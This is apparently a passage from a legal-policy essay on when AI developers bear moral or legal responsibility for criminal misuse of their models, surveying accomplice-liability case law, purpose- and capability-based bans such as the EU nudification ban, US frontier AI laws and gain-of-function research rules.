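In *Commercial AI, Conflict, and Moral Responsibility*, Trusilo and Danks (2024) argue that a developer is responsible for harm it didn't intend if it could reasonably have foreseen the use that led to the harm. They apply this to civilian AI used in war. Palantir, which sells software to armed forces, demonstrated a battlefield assistant that ran on an adapted version of an open-source language model from the group EleutherAI. Trusilo and Danks found no evidence that EleutherAI had designed the model for this purpose.

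They imagine a machine that will kill a random person if you take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. If you don't know about the machine and breathe at that rate, you cause a death but are not to blame for it. But if you throw a rock at someone's head, you can't escape responsibility by refusing to think about what will happen. Blame therefore depends on what you could have foreseen, whether or not you did. Not looking doesn't excuse the developer in case 1 if it could have foreseen the danger.

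Trusilo and Danks consider this responsibility partial and think developers can reduce or even remove it by taking precautions. Developers can test how much a model adds to people's abilities, for example by comparing what college students and experienced military commanders can do with it. They can also monitor how people use the model and report attempts to use it in conflict. Trusilo and Danks also recommend hiding a watermark in the model's weights so that investigators can trace a misused copy to its developer, though they knew of no such watermark at the time.

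Trusilo and Danks show that "we didn't intend it" is not a complete answer. They show less about whether intention matters at all, since they claim only that intentions alone don't settle responsibility. They also leave out developers that design AI explicitly for security applications, so they never compare incidental capabilities with deliberate ones.

They don't define "reasonably" foreseeable, because they think it is obvious that people could use almost any civilian AI system in a conflict. But if that is true, foreseeability can't help us tell a responsible developer from an irresponsible one, and we have to judge developers by their precautions. Foreseeability is more useful for a specific capability, such as writing exploits, which was easier to foresee in 2026 than in 2020, and easier for a large developer than for a small one.

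A foreseeable use can be good. Ukraine has used commercial facial recognition software to identify dead soldiers, and most people would not blame the software's maker for that. So to blame a developer for a foreseeable use, we must also know that the use was wrong and that the developer should have done more to prevent it.

### What people call intentional

A juror deciding whether a company caused a harm "intentionally" may not use the word as philosophers do. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested how 78 people in a Manhattan park used it. Everyone read a story in which a vice-president tells the chairman of the board that a new programme will increase profits. Some people read that it would also harm the environment, and others that it would help. In both versions the chairman says that he doesn't care at all about the environment and only wants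 to make money. The company starts the programme, and the predicted side effect follows.

When the programme harmed the environment, 82% of people said the chairman had harmed it intentionally. When it helped, only 23% said he had helped intentionally. Knobe found the same pattern in a second experiment with 42 people, about a lieutenant who orders his squad up a hill without caring what happens to them. When the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he had put them there intentionally. When it moved them out of the line of fire, only 30% said he had done so intentionally. Across both experiments, people rated blame for bad side effects at an average of 4.8 out of 6, but praise for good ones at only 1.4.

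Scanlon points out that "intentionally" has a wide sense, meaning only that someone knew what he was doing. In that sense the chairman certainly harmed the environment intentionally. But in the other version he also knew he was helping it, and most people denied that he did so intentionally, so the ambiguity can't explain the whole result.

Another explanation is that people say "intentionally" because they don't want to seem to excuse the chairman. Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood reported evidence for this in 2021. When they offered people a statement that the chairman harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally, and that he deserved blame, the usual result disappeared.

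In *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler suspected that people had agreed with this statement because of the part about blame. They asked 67 people to rank four statements. About 52% gave first place to the one that called the harm intentional and blamed the chairman, and only 21% to the one that blamed him but called the harm unintentional. In a second study, with 250 people, ratings hardly changed when people could see the alternatives. The samples were fairly small, and the researchers recruited participants through advertisements for a free personality test. But other researchers have found the original effect with different stories, languages and groups of people, so it appears robust.

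If we call a harm intentional partly because we disapprove of it, we can't then use the intention as an independent reason to disapprove. This is a problem for the argument that intended harm is worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who diverts a runaway trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. People may say that this person meant to kill the workman, yet deny it of someone who diverts the trolley to save five people, although the workman's death is no more useful in one case than in the other.

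A jury might therefore decide that the developer in case 3 harmed the patients intentionally, because it thinks badly of the company for leaving out a cheap safeguard. The experiments don't show how often juries would do this, since Knobe's chairman openly says he doesn't care, and few AI companies would say that. They also don't show that the jury would be right. Knobe wrote that ordinary language is no "court of final appeal", and that we might decide side effects are unintentional even if most people call them intentional. If legislators want "intentionally" to cover only what a developer was aiming at, they need to say so in the statute.

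### Whether jurors can tell knowledge from recklessness

Definitions don't always solve the problem. Shen and colleagues ran experiments on whether ordinary people can apply the Model Penal Code's four mental states, and whether their punishments follow the order the Code assumes. Some participants had no definitions, some read them once, some could consult them throughout, and others practised sorting examples first. According to the ABA Journal, the stories were about a man named John dropping planks onto a bike trail. In the worst version he is trying to injure noisy cyclists, and in the most innocent one a sudden wind makes him drop them.

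Even without the definitions, participants were good at recognising purposeful, negligent and blameless conduct. But they could not reliably tell knowing conduct, where the harm is practically certain, from reckless conduct, even with instructions like those jurors get. *Decoding Guilty Minds* (2018), a follow-up, says the punishments people chose in the earlier study suggested they saw no consistent moral distinction between the two.

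Shen and colleagues suggested improving the instructions to juries, redefining the two categories, or merging them, perhaps only for homicide, where the difference can greatly affect the sentence. We can't choose among these from the results alone. People may fail to see a distinction because it has little moral importance, or because it is real but hard to apply. Either way, if jurors can't apply it reliably, similar defendants may unfairly get very different sentences.

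The developer in case 5 could be one of those defendants, since its state of mind about the patients may lie on this boundary.

But Shen and colleagues tested only states of mind about *results*. They regard knowledge of an existing fact as much more straightforward, and a model's hacking skill is an existing fact by the time of release. Jurors would probably find it easier to decide whether the developer knew that its model could write exploits, because they could read the test reports and see who received them.

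## When someone else uses the model to do harm

In all five cases the patients are injured only because an attacker decides to use a model against their hospital. Most harms people fear from AI models work this way. A model can write an exploit or explain how to grow a pathogen, but a person usually has to choose the target and carry out the attack. The AI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are one exception.

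To hold a developer responsible for the attack itself, a court needs a reason to treat the developer as a party to somebody else's wrong, which is called secondary liability. Its main form is aiding and abetting, or helping someone commit a wrong, which exists in both criminal and civil law. An accomplice can face the same punishment as the person who commits the crime. That is one reason American courts require more than knowledge, since any large shop knows that some of its customers intend to do wrong.

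### What makes someone an accomplice

Under the federal test that Justice Elena Kagan set out in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), someone aids and abets a crime if he takes an active step to further it and intends to make it easier to commit. She relied on a 1938 formula by the federal appeals judge Learned Hand, who wrote that an accomplice takes part in the crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about".

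The accomplice must usually have helped with a particular crime. If he is accused of helping with a whole category of crimes, his help must have been "pervasive, systemic, and culpable". Failing to prevent a crime rarely counts unless he had a separate duty to act. Ordinary business that occasionally happens to help a criminal is unlikely to count either, even if the merchant knows that some of his customers will misuse what he sells.

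Other judges thought Hand's standard was too lenient. In 1940 John Parker, a judge on the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeal court for Virginia and some neighbouring states, wrote that a seller who knows his buyer is planning a serious crime can't excuse himself by saying he merely made a sale. On this view the seller's knowledge is enough, whether or not he hopes the crime will succeed.

The argument for Parker's standard is that the seller's indifference makes the victim no better off, and the seller could have refused. The argument for Hand's is that sellers who feared prison would turn away anyone who looked suspicious, including many innocent people, and that someone who doesn't care about a burglary deserves less punishment than the burglar. The Model Penal Code adopts Hand's standard, requiring an accomplice to have the purpose of promoting or facilitating the offence. New York compromised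 with a lesser crime, "criminal facilitation," for people who supply the means for a crime while believing they are probably helping a criminal.

### From video recorders to internet connections

The Supreme Court has returned to this question five times in cases about companies whose products other people misused.

In the first, *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because some owners of its Betamax video recorder used it to copy the studios' programmes. According to the extract from the judgment in *Internet Law 2006*, a set of course materials, the studios blamed Sony's marketing of the machine and sought nothing from the viewers. The Court found for Sony because the recorder had substantial lawful uses, mainly recording programmes to watch later. Sony must have known that some people would use it unlawfully, but that was not enough to make it liable.

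According to the Congressional Research Service, Grokster and StreamCast, two companies that gave away file-sharing software, relied on the same defence and at first won. People had downloaded their software more than 100 million times, and a statistician working for the film studios found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005, reproduced by WIPO), the Supreme Court ruled against both companies because of their intent. StreamCast had targeted users of Napster, a file-sharing service that copyright owners were suing, and had prepared advertisements calling itself the "#1 alternative to Napster". Its chief technology officer said that the goal was "to get in trouble with the law and get sued", for the publicity. Both companies made their money from advertising, so they earned more when people copied more, and neither tried to filter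 out copyrighted files. The Court held that a company is liable if it distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright", as shown by clear statements or other active steps. It added that the failure to filter would not have been enough without other evidence of intent.

In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an ISIS attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook. They said that ISIS supporters recruited and raised money on the companies' platforms, and that the companies knew this and removed too little. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. It described the companies' relationship with ISIS as "arm's length, passive, and largely indifferent", like their relationship with more than a billion other users. It resolved a similar case against Google on the same ground. According to the Transnational Litigation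 Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, this let the Court avoid a question about Section 230, a statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

In *Smith & Wesson*, the Mexican government sued seven American gun manufacturers, claiming that as many as 90% of the guns recovered at Mexican crime scenes came from the United States. Federal law blocks most lawsuits against gun makers over other people's crimes, but allows them if the maker itself knowingly broke a gun law. Mexico therefore had to show that the manufacturers had aided illegal sales by gun shops. It claimed that they supplied dealers they knew were selling to traffickers, failed to impose obvious controls such as a ban on bulk sales, and designed guns to appeal to drug cartels, including a pistol with a portrait of the revolutionary Emiliano Zapata.

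All nine justices rejected Mexico's claim. They had little doubt that illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it. But the manufacturers sold to independent wholesalers, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico had not identified the rogue dealers or given grounds for thinking that the manufacturers had. Kagan also doubted whether selling to a known rogue dealer on the same terms as everyone else could be enough. The gun designs did not support the claim either, because many law-abiding people buy military-style rifles, and guns bearing Zapata's image may appeal to many law-abiding Hispanic Americans.

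Kagan contrasted the gun makers with Direct Sales, a mail-order pharmacy whose conviction the Court had upheld in 1943. A typical doctor needed at most 400 quarter-grain morphine tablets a year. The pharmacy sold one small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. It gave him special discounts and used high-pressure sales methods, although the authorities had warned it that doctors who were breaking the law were buying from it.

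*Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, went furthest in protecting suppliers. Cox provides internet connections to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for record companies sent it 163,148 notices about connections used to copy music illegally. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it cut off only 32 subscribers for copying, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit set aside the amount but still held Cox liable, because it had supplied a service to people it knew would use it to infringe. Parker had taken a similar view in the same court 84 years earlier.

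The Supreme Court reversed that decision. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a legal information site, a provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about the infringement and failing to act is not enough. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, notes that the Court seemingly rejected the standard that appeal courts had used for over 50 years, under which someone who knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it was liable.

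Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the new limit. She thought the ordinary law of aiding and abetting should apply, and that it sometimes allows a court to infer intent from near-certain knowledge, as in the case of the boy who moved the chair. If you give someone a gun, certain that he will shoot somebody with it, a court could find that you intentionally aided the shooting even if you didn't want it to happen. Cox knew much less. It learned from a notice that someone using a certain connection had copied music, but the connection might serve a family or a whole university dormitory. Sotomayor also complained that providers could now sell connections to every known infringer "without lifting a finger to prevent infringement".

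### The general service and the tailored one

The companies that won these cases all sold the same thing to everyone on much the same terms. Grokster, StreamCast and Direct Sales shaped part of their business around the wrongdoers, for example by advertising to them or giving them discounts. A company is much safer from liability if everything it does would make just as much sense if all its customers were honest.

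*Cox* is a copyright case, and Thomas relied partly on the Court's reluctance to extend copyright liability without action by Congress. An injured patient would usually sue under state law, and a state court could prefer Sotomayor's view. But the Court took a similar approach in cases about terrorism and gun crime, where the harm is far worse than lost music sales, so its approach seems unlikely to be limited to copyright.

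Unlike Cox, an AI company that hosts its own model can see and refuse individual requests. If it learns that an account is being used to break into a hospital and keeps serving that account, it has the specific knowledge that Sotomayor found missing. Thomas's rule would still protect the company if a court applied it outside copyright. Kagan's opinion leaves more room for liability, because the gun makers she was discussing sold through middlemen and did not know who the offenders were. A developer that publishes its model's weights is more like those gun makers.

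A model also adapts its help to each customer. Cox gave music pirates the same connection as its other customers, but a model may write an attack for one criminal's chosen target. If an employee knowingly did this, it would be strong evidence that he wanted the attack to succeed. But nobody at the company decided to write that attack, and perhaps nobody ever saw it. The Court has not had to decide whether help that a machine composes for one criminal counts as special treatment by the company. A developer would argue that the model treats everyone alike because it does whatever each customer asks. This argument is reasonable if the company trains its model to refuse criminal requests, but weaker if it does not.

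### Proving purpose from conduct

Companies rarely state in writing that they want a crime to succeed, so prosecutors have to infer that intent from what the company did. Just Security compares two American prosecutions with very different outcomes.

Backpage was a classified advertising website that the Justice Department called the internet's leading forum for prostitution ads. In 2018 the department seized the site and charged seven people under a statute that requires intent to promote or facilitate unlawful activity. According to the indictment, Backpage's staff removed explicit offers of sex for money from ads before publishing them, taught advertisers how to word their ads to get past the site's own rules, and limited the number of reports they sent to the national centre for missing and exploited children. After its competitor Craigslist closed its adult section, Backpage sought that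 market. Its chief executive and its sales and marketing director pleaded guilty and testified against their colleagues. In 2023 a jury convicted three more officers, including the co-founder Michael Lacey, who was convicted only of money laundering.

In 2014 the Justice Department charged the delivery company FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, which sold controlled medicines to people who had only filled in a questionnaire. Prosecutors said that drug regulators and Congress had warned FedEx repeatedly, and that it kept shipping for some pharmacies after learning that their owners had been arrested. Its rival UPS had paid $40 million to settle similar allegations. FedEx went to trial, but prosecutors dropped the case four days later without explanation. The judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove FedEx intended anyone to distribute drugs illegally. He had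 also asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who had been in regular contact with FedEx and had never told it to stop shipping for any pharmacy.

If the allegations were true, both companies knew what some of their customers were doing. But Backpage's staff coached advertisers on how to disguise prostitution, which only a customer with something to hide would need, while FedEx gave the online pharmacies the same delivery service it gave everyone else. The pharmacies were also a small part of FedEx's business. According to Just Security, prosecutors are likely to look for the same signs in an AI company, such as setting up a model to make prohibited content easier to produce, advising users on how to get around its safeguards, or seeking out customers in a market known for crime.

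The comparison has limits because the FedEx case never reached a verdict. The case shows how hard the prosecutors' task was, but a judge or jury might have convicted on fuller evidence. Federal prosecutors have since promised restraint. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then the acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, told a cryptocurrency audience that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He added that the law is neutral between technologies, so the same should hold for AI. But his speech doesn't bind later officials or the states.

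### Florida's investigation of OpenAI

On 21 April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting at Florida State University that killed two people in 2025. He said that ChatGPT had "offered significant advice" to the suspected gunman, according to Politico's *When AI advice enters a murder case* (2026). If a person had been on the other end of the screen, he said, prosecutors "would be charging them with murder". Legal scholars told Politico that proving that OpenAI had criminal intent would be a major difficulty.

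Uthmeier's comparison assumes that the person would have understood what the gunman was planning. An expert who answers a stranger's questions about guns may well be a murderer if he realises that he is helping to plan a shooting and carries on, but not if he suspects nothing. So prosecutors would have to show what the suspect had revealed in his conversations with ChatGPT, and that somebody at OpenAI knew of it and wanted to help him. The second step looks much harder, since ChatGPT is a very general service and its answers normally reach the user without any employee reading them. If no one at OpenAI knew about the conversations, the company knew less about the gunman than Cox knew about its subscribers.

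On 1 June the state also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that the company's misrepresentations and carelessness "aided and abetted" mass shooters. But the legal claims are for unfair and deceptive trade practices and public nuisance, which don't require the state to prove that OpenAI wanted anyone to be shot.

The criminal investigation was still under way on 8 September (Rohrer, *Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). That day Uthmeier said he would push for new laws imposing criminal penalties on companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026), which suggests he doubts that existing law is enough. Later that month he made a new filing in the civil case to restrict OpenAI's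 development work (Rohrer, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*, 2026). At that point the state was still only considering criminal charges.

### Which of the five developers is an accomplice

The developer in case 1 didn't know that its model could hack, so it can't have wanted to help anyone hack with it. The developer in case 2 knew about the skill and may have known that some users would misuse it, but the social media companies and the gun makers also knew that some people would misuse their products.

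The developer in case 3 is no more liable as an accomplice than the one in case 2. It left out a cheap precaution, which makes case 3 worse, but in *Twitter* the Court held that a company does not aid and abet just because it could have done more to reduce its users' crimes.

A prosecutor could instead charge the developer in case 3 with its own crime, based on recklessness. Indiana prosecutors tried this against Ford after a Pinto's fuel tank caught fire and killed three people. They argued that Ford's executives had known about the flaw and put cost savings first, but the jury acquitted the company. According to Just Security, a similar charge against an AI developer would probably require that the developer had received repeated, credible warnings that people were using the model for specific and serious harm, and had decided not to adopt a feasible and widely recognised safeguard.

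The developer in case 4 trained its model to break into computers, but that does not make the model a service tailored to wrongdoing. Under *Cox*, a service is tailored to wrongdoing only if it has no substantial lawful use, and testing a hospital's defences with the hospital's permission is lawful and valuable. The developer also did not encourage any attacker. Its position would change if its sales staff realised a customer was a criminal and offered him a discount for buying more, as Direct Sales did with the doctor.

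Only the developer in case 5 is likely to be an accomplice. Even if it claimed to care only about its customers' money, its conduct would probably show that it wanted their attacks to work, for instance if it updated the model whenever hospitals fixed their software, or helped customers whose attacks had failed. It doesn't need to have wanted any patient to be hurt. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who purposely helps with the conduct that causes a death can be guilty of manslaughter if he was reckless about the death. Statutes against tools made for crime may also apply to this developer directly, even if it can't be linked to a particular attack.

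So the law on accomplices treats case 5 differently from the other four, and it gives the developer in case 4 the same protection as developers whose models acquired the skill by accident.

### A principle or a problem of proof

One could argue that the developers in cases 1 to 4 escape liability only because purpose is hard to prove. *Grokster* partly supports this. StreamCast might have won if its executives had been more discreet, even with the same software and just as much music copied. A developer that secretly hopes for criminal customers could likewise advertise to security professionals, keep its intent out of its emails and look like the developer in case 4.

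But in *Cox*, the record companies could show that Cox had received thousands of notices, and the Court accepted that it knew people were using its connections to infringe. They lost because Thomas held that this knowledge, however well proved, was not intent. In *Smith & Wesson*, too, the Court believed that the manufacturers knew in general about illegal sales, but called this indifference. The suppliers of general services would therefore have won even if a court had known exactly what they were thinking, unless it had found that they wanted to help.

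There are good reasons for this principle. A supplier liable for every crime it could predict would have to watch its customers closely or refuse to serve anyone who seemed risky, which would burden the honest majority. In *Grokster* the Court also worried that liability based merely on a product's potential for unlawful use could hold back useful technology. These reasons are strongest when the supplier knows only that some of its customers are criminals, and much weaker when it knows which ones and could easily stop them. Sotomayor's version therefore seems more sensible for companies that can see what their users are doing.

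The principle protects developers from liability for incidental capabilities because the models that have them are useful for many other things. It would also protect a developer that targeted a capability with substantial lawful uses, but not one that discovered an incidental skill and then marketed it to criminals.

It also applies only when a company is treated as a party to someone else's wrong. Mexico mostly alleged negligence, and had to argue that the gun makers were accomplices only because a federal statute blocked that simpler claim. The statute doesn't cover AI companies, so the patients in case 3 could still sue the developer for its own negligence in leaving out a cheap precaution.

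## Rules that look at what a tool was made for or can do

A company is liable as an accomplice only if it wanted the crime to succeed, and few companies leave proof of that. Legislators can avoid this problem by banning tools designed for crime, which lets a court judge the maker's purpose from the product and its marketing. They can also ignore purpose and regulate any product that has a certain capability. A developer whose model became dangerous by accident has a good defence under the first kind of rule but not under the second. Some of the newest rules, including the European Union's ban on AI "nudification" apps, combine the two approaches.

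### Tools designed for crime

In 1998 the US Congress banned tools for breaking the digital locks on films, music and software. The statute, published on govinfo, prohibits making or supplying a product that is "primarily designed or produced for the purpose of circumventing" a measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. The ban also covers products that have little other commercial use or that the seller markets for breaking the locks. A seller can violate it even if no customer ever copies anything.

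In 2000, film studios won a case under this law against a hacker magazine that had posted DeCSS, a program that unscrambled DVDs. The defendants said its authors had wanted to play DVDs on Linux computers. Judge Lewis Kaplan considered this motive irrelevant because the program's purpose was to defeat the scrambling.

On that reasoning, a similar ban on hacking tools would catch the developer in case 4, because its model is made to break into computers, even though the further aim is to protect hospitals. Congress foresaw this problem and wrote exceptions for encryption research and security testing into the copyright statute. A legislature could also define the forbidden act as one done without permission. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, which reprints the statute, shows that Congress did so by defining circumvention as getting past a lock "without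 the authority of the copyright owner".

Britain's law on hacking tools depends more on the supplier's state of mind. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make or supply an article, including a program, intending that someone use it for a hacking offence, or to supply one "believing that it is likely to be used" in that way. Read literally, the belief test could make the developer in case 2 guilty, since it may be practically certain that at least one of its millions of users will hack somebody. Under official guidance, prosecutors should consider whether an article has many legitimate users, which reduces this risk.

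The newest British offence of this sort is about AI. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child sexual abuse images, or to possess or supply such a thing. A "thing" can be a program, a file or an online service, and the maximum sentence is five years. The section had no start date as of July 2026.

Parliament was responding to people who take an ordinary image model, train it further on abuse images or on pictures of a particular child, and sell the result. The government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers", but the section contains no such exemption. Developers of ordinary models have to rely on the words "for use", since only the person who adapted the model made it for generating abuse images. A website that stores other people's models is not liable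 unless it learns that one of them is an abuse-image generator and fails to remove it promptly.

Design is good evidence of purpose when a developer has trained a model on thousands of abuse images, because the developer can hardly give an innocent explanation. It is much weaker evidence when the model can hack. The developers in cases 4 and 5 could have used the same training data and produced identical weights, and then we could tell them apart only by their customers and advertising. This is why the American ban on lock-breaking tools needs its rule about marketing, and why the Supreme Court in *Cox* treated inducing customers to break the law separately from tailoring a service to lawbreaking.

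### The ban on "nudification"

A second British offence, in force since 29 June 2026, covers tools made to create fake intimate pictures of real people, even if the maker denies that purpose. Under section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a tool counts as made for that use if "a reasonable person (having regard to all the circumstances)" would think so. The maker of a website with an "undress" button therefore can't avoid liability just by calling it a fashion service. The maker has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to stop people from creating such pictures without the subject's consent.

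The European Union has gone further. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reported that EU lawmakers agreed to their ban in May 2026, after global outrage over nude images that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok had made of people without their consent. Grok is a general chatbot, so a ban limited to apps designed for nudification would probably not have covered it.

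The enacted text, in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A company may not put such a system on the market if "that generation or manipulation is the intended purpose of the AI system". It also may not do so if two other things are both true:

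- the system's design, training or capabilities make such images "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", and users can get them without significant technical modification;
- the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent the images and correct any misuse that comes to light.

So the ban covers a company that never wanted its system to produce such images but failed to guard against it. The regulation's preamble lists safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abusive users. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art, account for the tricks users can be expected to try, and demonstrably prevent the images or make them sufficiently unlikely.

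The preamble adds that the ban should not stop companies from "developing the technical capabilities" to generate images. A developer may therefore build a model that could produce the forbidden pictures, whether or not it intended that ability, as long as it doesn't release the model without safeguards. A user, by contrast, breaks the law only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Someone who gets a forbidden image by accident doesn't break the ban, though the company that supplied the system may have.

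While the ban was under negotiation, the campaign group AlgorithmWatch (2026) argued that providers with proper safeguards should not be liable when other people misuse or "jailbreak" their systems (trick them into ignoring their restrictions). It was especially worried about developers of open-source models. The final text gives providers most of this protection, but requires them to plan for foreseeable jailbreaks and respond to reported ones.

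The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026. According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, the Commission published draft guidelines the same day and will take comments until 8 January 2027. Companies therefore do not yet know exactly which safeguards will satisfy regulators. Violations can bring the highest fines in the AI Act.

### Intended purpose and systemic risk

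Elsewhere in the AI Act, some duties depend on a product's purpose and others on its capability. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) explains that the Act classes an AI system as "high-risk" mainly because of its intended uses and predictable misuses in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and education. A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it is technically simple.

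Under the Act, a system's intended purpose depends mainly on what its provider writes in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. This makes the purpose easy to check, but gives the provider some control over its own duties. Under an amendment in the 2026 regulation, for example, a company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's role. The original provider must normally help that company comply, but can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one.

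General-purpose models have no single purpose to base such a classification on. The Act places extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it identifies by their "high impact capabilities". It presumes that a model has such capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations. The Commission can also designate a model based on factors such as its test results, its autonomy, how readily it learns new tasks and how many businesses use it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are the same whether or not the developer intended the model to have a dangerous capability such as hacking.

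Kierans and colleagues see this distinction as recognition that a general model can be dangerous because of what it can do, before anyone has chosen a use for it. They would extend the developer's duty of care to cover training. The Act mostly does not go that far, because Article 2(8), as reproduced in a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. By contrast, a person can commit the British abuse-image offence by making the tool, even if nobody else ever gets it.

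### The American frontier laws

Three American states also base their rules on capability, or at least a rough measure of it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* compares California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and put most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

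Under SB 315, these large developers must publish a safety framework and file a report before they release a new or substantially modified model. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and undergo an annual independent third-party audit begin a year later. JURIST's *Illinois governor enacts legislation holding AI companies accountable for safety risks* describes the audit requirement as the first in any state's AI law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Injured people can't sue under the law, which is separate from SB 3444, an Illinois bill about developers' liability.

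The three laws define a "catastrophic risk" in almost the same words. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, escapes its developer's or user's control, or carries out a cyberattack or other serious crime without supervision. The developer's intent makes no difference, but the risk must be one it could foresee.

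The attack on the hospital would probably not count, because it might injure fewer than 50 patients and because a human attacker directs the model in the five cases. The developer would still have to publish and follow its framework, but because of the model's size, not its ability to hack.

Legislators use computing power as a stand-in for capability because a developer can calculate it in advance and can't easily dispute the result. But a small model may be dangerous too. *Double-edged tech*, a 2024 briefing from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, noted that smaller, specialised models could already serve particular military purposes, including the development of biological weapons. The developer in case 5, which sells to criminals, may need only a modest model that is good at one thing. If so, it has no duties to the state under these laws, while the careful developer of a large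 general model must file many reports.

According to the same briefing, older controls on dual-use exports have the reverse gap. They cover software for developing weapons but generally exclude publicly available software, so they might not cover a public chatbot that happens to provide detailed information about weapons.

### Hazardous research

Biologists had to deal with incidental hazards long before AI developers did. Vaccine makers need dangerous germs, so the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, does not ban them outright. Its first article forbids states to develop, produce, acquire or keep biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It covers germs that nobody had thought of in 1975, and it lets a state keep a germ for making vaccines while forbidding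 it to put the same germ in a warhead.

The ban covers *keeping* an agent, so a state that produces a deadlier virus by mistake still needs a peaceful reason to hold on to it. If we applied the same idea to AI models, why a developer left a capability in would matter more than how it arose. Hacking skill would be easy to justify by that test, but detailed knowledge of how to make a virus more infectious would not be, at least in a chatbot for the general public. The number of users given a capability is a rough counterpart to the quantity of an agent. A laboratory that can justify a vial of anthrax can't justify a tonne, and a developer that can justify giving a capability to a hundred vetted laboratories may be unable to justify giving it to everyone.

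In 2001, Australian researchers reported just such an accident with mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice. They were working on a contraceptive vaccine to control mouse plagues, and added a gene for interleukin-4, a signalling molecule, hoping to strengthen the antibody response. The gene suppressed the immune cells that kill infected cells. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox and some that had been vaccinated. People feared the same change might make smallpox deadlier.

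The mousepox researchers had not aimed to make a more lethal virus, but the result was to some extent foreseeable. In 1996 a team that included one of them, Ian Ramshaw, had reported that the same gene made infection with a related virus worse in mice. A rule based on purpose would not have covered the experiment, but one based on what experts could anticipate might have led somebody to look up the earlier paper.

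Under a 2012 US policy, researchers with federal funding had to submit work for review if it could be "reasonably anticipated" to produce something that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm. The policy covered only seven types of experiment on 15 listed agents, which did not include mousepox. A broader policy that kept the "reasonably anticipated" test was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

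The day before, President Donald Trump ordered officials to replace it and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which gives a germ new and harmful properties. His order covers projects that could have significant consequences for society and that "seek or achieve" one of seven outcomes, such as making a vaccine less effective. Because it includes the word "achieve", the order also covers accidental results like the mousepox virus.

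The replacement came in July 2026, and CIDRAP reported it under the headline *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute that followed, gives the details. The policy largely repeats the order's language and seems to cover every pathogen. Before they apply for funding, researchers must identify any project that might produce a seriously harmful agent and assess its risks and benefits. An independent committee then reviews projects that may involve dangerous gain-of-function work, which the funding agency used to do. The government won't fund the seven kinds of work at all, and researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not bind privately funded laboratories, which the government hopes to cover through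 new legislation.

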